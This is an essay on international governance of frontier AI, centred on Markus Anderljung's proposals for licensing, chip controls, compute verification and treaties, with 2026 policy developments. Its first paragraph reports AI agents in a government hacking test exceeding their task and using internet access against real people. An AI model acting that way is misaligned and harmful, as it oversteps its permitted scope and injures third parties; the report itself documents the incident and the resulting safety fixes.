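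The British institute is more open, but it too answers to politicians because it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also disclosed a serious accident in August. AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Companies and foreign governments now have a fair reason to ask how safely testers work before sharing a model with them.

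The AI Security Institute has also kept up its research, including a study of how AI persuades people and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It found that the open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When tests of a closed model reveal a dangerous hacking ability, governments may therefore have less than half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it.

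## Whether frontier AI needs international agreements or new institutions

The summits and the Network have produced nothing that binds governments. A treaty could bind them, as could a new international body with powers over its members. Anderljung's work bears on whether states need such an agreement and whether they could get each other to comply with one. He has been fairly clear that rivalry between states is dangerous, but much less clear that a treaty is the answer.

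### Rivalry between states

Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2023, Anderljung said he was "pretty worried" about competition between nation-states, because they have no higher power to help them avoid fighting each other. He doesn't think competition is always harmful. In the Industrial Revolution, a country that wanted to keep up probably had to educate its people and give women jobs and the vote. With AI, however, he expected competition to favour building new systems very fast without knowing what they would do, and then handing over more and more tasks to them.

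If two governments each fear that the other will race ahead, neither can safely slow down alone, even if both would like to. This is the usual starting point for a treaty, but Anderljung didn't go on to propose one. When Rodriguez asked what governments should do most urgently, he called for proper regulation of frontier models and gave as examples national regulators of the kind that oversee banks and aircraft. This mostly national remedy for an international problem makes sense if nearly all the leading developers are in one country, but less sense the closer China comes to catching up.

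Garfinkel and colleagues proposed their working group on new institutions because there was not yet an authoritative study of whether frontier AI requires any. They gave the example of an "IPCC for AI", named after the UN's climate panel. The UN now has a similar scientific panel on AI. It published its first report in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Such a panel can help governments agree on the evidence, but it can't stop two countries from racing each other to develop AI.

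### Licences and chips

Anderljung's fullest answer on feasibility is *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe*, an August 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security. Their proposal does not require a treaty. They consider a pause unrealistic because the models are too valuable to the companies spending billions on them. They would rather control who gets the chips and license the developers who use them.

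Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and Anderljung and Scharre note that only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply the equipment to make these chips. The US and its partners had already restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anderljung and Scharre wanted to add a registry of chip owners to stop smugglers from diverting chips to banned buyers.

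The licensing regime would be American, run by a new agency, perhaps in the Commerce or Energy Department. Each frontier developer would send the agency a risk assessment before training began, and the agency could demand changes, such as better protection against theft. After training, the developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities and for whether people could control it, and outside teams would look for flaws. The agency would then decide whether the company could release the model widely, only with safeguards, or not at all. It could also withdraw a model later. In the interview, Anderljung favoured licensing the company as well as each release, but was less certain about licensing each training run.

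This plan needs at most three governments for the chips and one for the licences. The Foreign Affairs article predicts that it will only delay the spread of powerful AI, because theft, cheaper computing and more efficient training will eventually give many people access to very capable models. It says governments should use the delay to build defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage and airports for new pathogens, and using AI to find and patch software flaws. In the interview, Anderljung compared this to crossing a minefield. The leading developers find and flag the mines, but society also has to disarm them because the flags won't stop everyone who follows.

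In 2023 Anderljung roughly estimated that open models were about two years behind the best ones, and he guessed that the gap might grow a little. The AI Security Institute recently put the gap for hacking at four to seven months, which suggests that it has shrunk. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, and nobody has tried the full plan because Congress never set up the licensing agency. Still, a delay of a few months gives society very little time to counter any threat.

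The plan would also work better for some dangers than others. Anderljung expected that defenders with a newer model could often handle attackers with an older one. But he conceded that having the newer model matters much less for biological weapons, where the main question is whether the attacker's model is good enough to help make one.

### Chip controls and the invitation to China

The chip controls target China, while Anderljung signed posts in favor of including China in the summits. These positions are compatible in principle. Rivals have negotiated arms limits while denying each other technology, and countries that control the supply of chips can offer access to them in return for cooperation. But China might just as reasonably conclude that any agreed limit would keep it permanently in second place.

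The more practical problem is that export controls can lose their effect over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which lists Anderljung as one of eight primary authors, warns that export controls give the targeted country a stronger reason to make its own chips and can raise tensions. If China succeeds in doing so, more of the world's chips will come from factories outside any Western registry, and a later agreement will be harder to verify. Controls that gain time now may reduce the trust and oversight that a treaty would need.

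The paper describes a more targeted form of control, in which a chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely, so that the rules restrict dangerous uses rather than whole countries. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative and worry that hackers could use them to disable computing infrastructure. China also seems very unlikely to rely on chips that Washington could switch off.

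Beijing is now considering its own export controls. A draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026).

### How rules can spread without a treaty

National rules can spread abroad if companies or other governments adopt them voluntarily. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread in both ways. They call the effect *de facto* when companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere because a single version is cheaper, and *de jure* when other governments write similar laws.

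For the *de facto* effect, they list five conditions that make it more likely:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product dearer or slightly worse.
- Keeping separate compliant and non-compliant versions is expensive.

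The last condition matters a lot for frontier models. Anderljung explained in the interview that if a rule forces a company to do a new training run, the company will probably train one compliant model and sell it everywhere. He compared this to the "California effect", in which California's emission limits spread to other American states because carmakers didn't want two production lines. But if the company can comply by fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training, it can make a European version and leave the others unchanged.

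Governments might copy EU law because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in international bodies or through trade rules, or because their own companies already comply with it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the US to copy it, since China had borrowed from EU law before.

Anderljung wanted rules to cover any model that a company puts on a country's market, because few companies will give up customers in the US or the EU. A rule that covered only models trained in the country would be easy to avoid, since a developer could train in a data centre abroad. He told Rodriguez that regulation in the US alone would be much less valuable than wider regulation, though still well worth having.

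For frontier models, the prediction has held up in part. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that lawmakers might add requirements for general-purpose models to the Act, and lawmakers did. The fuller safety frameworks that big American developers have since published describe how a whole company works, so they can't easily apply in Europe alone. But American deadlines also helped prompt these frameworks, so EU rules aren't the only cause. California's law resembles the EU code, but both follow the Seoul commitments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that California copied the EU.

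The US government's hostility to foreign rules also works against the Brussels Effect. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, argues that Europe will have to follow the American lead, which is nearly the reverse of that effect.

Even a strong Brussels Effect would leave gaps. A rule about what companies sell in Europe has little effect on a Chinese model sold only in China. It may also not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, which is where AI would speed up AI development.

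### Checking an agreement by counting chips

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be far harder to bring under arms control than nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count warheads, while AI advances in people's heads and in laboratories. Sastry and colleagues quote this objection and reply that AI depends on chips, which are physical and can be counted. A few companies dominate chip production, large clusters of chips need a lot of power, and a government can deny someone a chip much more easily than an algorithm.

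Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Under an international registry, manufacturers would put a unique identifier on each advanced chip and sellers would report every transfer, so auditors could notice missing chips. Secret production would be difficult because few factories can make chips near the state of the art.

Inspectors would then need to know roughly what the chips are doing. Data-centre operators already record how many hours each customer uses, since they bill by the hour. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Anderljung and his co-authors suggested in 2023 for identifying frontier models. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak, a developer with 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about 97 days. With 3,000 chips it would take more than two and a half years, so inspectors could largely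 ignore a site of that size.

Network traffic can also suggest whether a cluster is training a model, since a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. For stronger proof, chips could keep tamper-resistant logs, which a developer could use to show inspectors how much computing a training run took without revealing the model. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Sastry and colleagues think more research on such tools could "make strong international agreements on AI viable".

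The tools might also reduce suspicion, since a government that can see what a rival's data centres are doing has less reason to assume the worst. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers pressured American leaders to build more missiles.

The weak point is that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing, the 3,000-chip site can do it in 97 days, and inspectors have to watch many more sites. Some dangerous specialised models already need little computing. Anderljung accepted in the interview that falling compute requirements would be a big challenge. He returned to verification in September 2024 on the podcast AI and You, in an interview that also covered the difference between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The following week's episode covered schemes to verify hardware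 and who should set safety standards.

Verification is still a research problem. On a June 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Janet Egan, who co-wrote the compute paper, and Tim Fist discussed what technology the US and China would need before they could trust each other to keep to red lines on AI.

### Treaties and international projects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has made the most far-reaching proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the US and China to halt dangerous progress until it can continue safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the draft with the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments would monitor training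 runs above one threshold and ban them above another. The draft would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

Anderljung and Scharre also rely on controlling chips, but they do so to give society time to prepare. They assume that with enough time, society can learn to live with widely available powerful AI. MIRI argues that one uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could be fatal, in which case better DNA screening and software patches won't save anyone. Action by a few allied states isn't enough if MIRI is right about the danger. But if Anderljung and Scharre are right that powerful AI will spread whatever governments do, the treaty would also only delay it, though perhaps for longer.

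In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has settled which conditions should decide when a halt or other limits are relaxed. This seems a serious gap, since governments will hesitate to agree to a limit without knowing how it could end. The compute paper describes one possible mechanism, a "compute reserve" run by one or more governments, which would buy most new advanced chips and review the risks every six months or so. If AI were moving too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might release only half of the chips that companies had ordered and hold the rest until the next review.

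Sastry and colleagues also consider a shared laboratory for frontier AI, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Rival states could build trust by increasing their investments in step with each other, and a country that had put a large share of its chips into the laboratory would find it harder to run a secret project of the same size. But they warn that the laboratory could be one of the most radical expansions of international power in history, and that an oppressive government might capture it. The paper doesn't recommend either institution, and its authors disagree about which of its ideas are desirable, so neither counts as Anderljung's proposal.

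A narrower deal looks more realistic. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes that the two countries base an agreement on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. A Chinese framework already has a special tier near that level, and a bipartisan American draft bill aims for something comparable. The agreement would cover only the gravest risks, and the article describes testing before deployment as the strongest common ground.

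*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* also supports a selective approach. It finds strong benefits from international work on testing models, monitoring incidents and overseeing companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits from work on chip distribution. States could therefore leave chip controls to a small group and still cooperate widely on testing.

Recent events support the sceptics. The United States rejected global governance of AI outright at New Delhi, and Brookings sees the split with China widening. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unachievable. Sastry and colleagues doubted in 2024 that rules on the pace of AI could cover rival blocs, though they also thought that slowing down alone might achieve little.

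### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. These appeals weaken the 2023 article's premise that companies would never agree to stop because the models were worth too much, but they don't overturn it, since Amodei opposes a general pause.

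In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation that closely resembles what Anderljung described to 80,000 Hours three years earlier. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, and Anderljung similarly pointed to bank regulators who sit in on meetings at large banks. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training, which a licence for training runs would also allow. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This is similar to a rule Anderljung floated, under which a company could scale up only by a set multiple of the last model shown to be safe enough.

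The resemblance doesn't mean that Anderljung supports Amodei's plan. The plan's best-known critic, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In his 2023 interview, Anderljung took that risk seriously but thought people tended to overrate it. He suggested opening the rule-making to outsiders and having staff wait before moving between regulators and companies.

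American legislation would still not cover China. An interviewee in a 2026 piece by Tom Reed thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier AI substantially. But some of them would presumably have to be Chinese, and the Chinese leaders may suspect that a slowdown proposed by the American leaders would protect the American lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

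Britain wants to pursue an international agreement on AI through the G20, which includes both the US and China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on such guardrails, but only if the US and China take part.

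The compact puts international agreement before national law, the reverse of the order Anderljung's work suggests. Ritchie and colleagues recommended a British regulator for frontier AI, and the Brussels Effect starts with a law in one place that others then follow. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). This order has some merit because Britain's market is small, but if the G20 talks take a long time, Britain may end up with neither an agreement nor a law.
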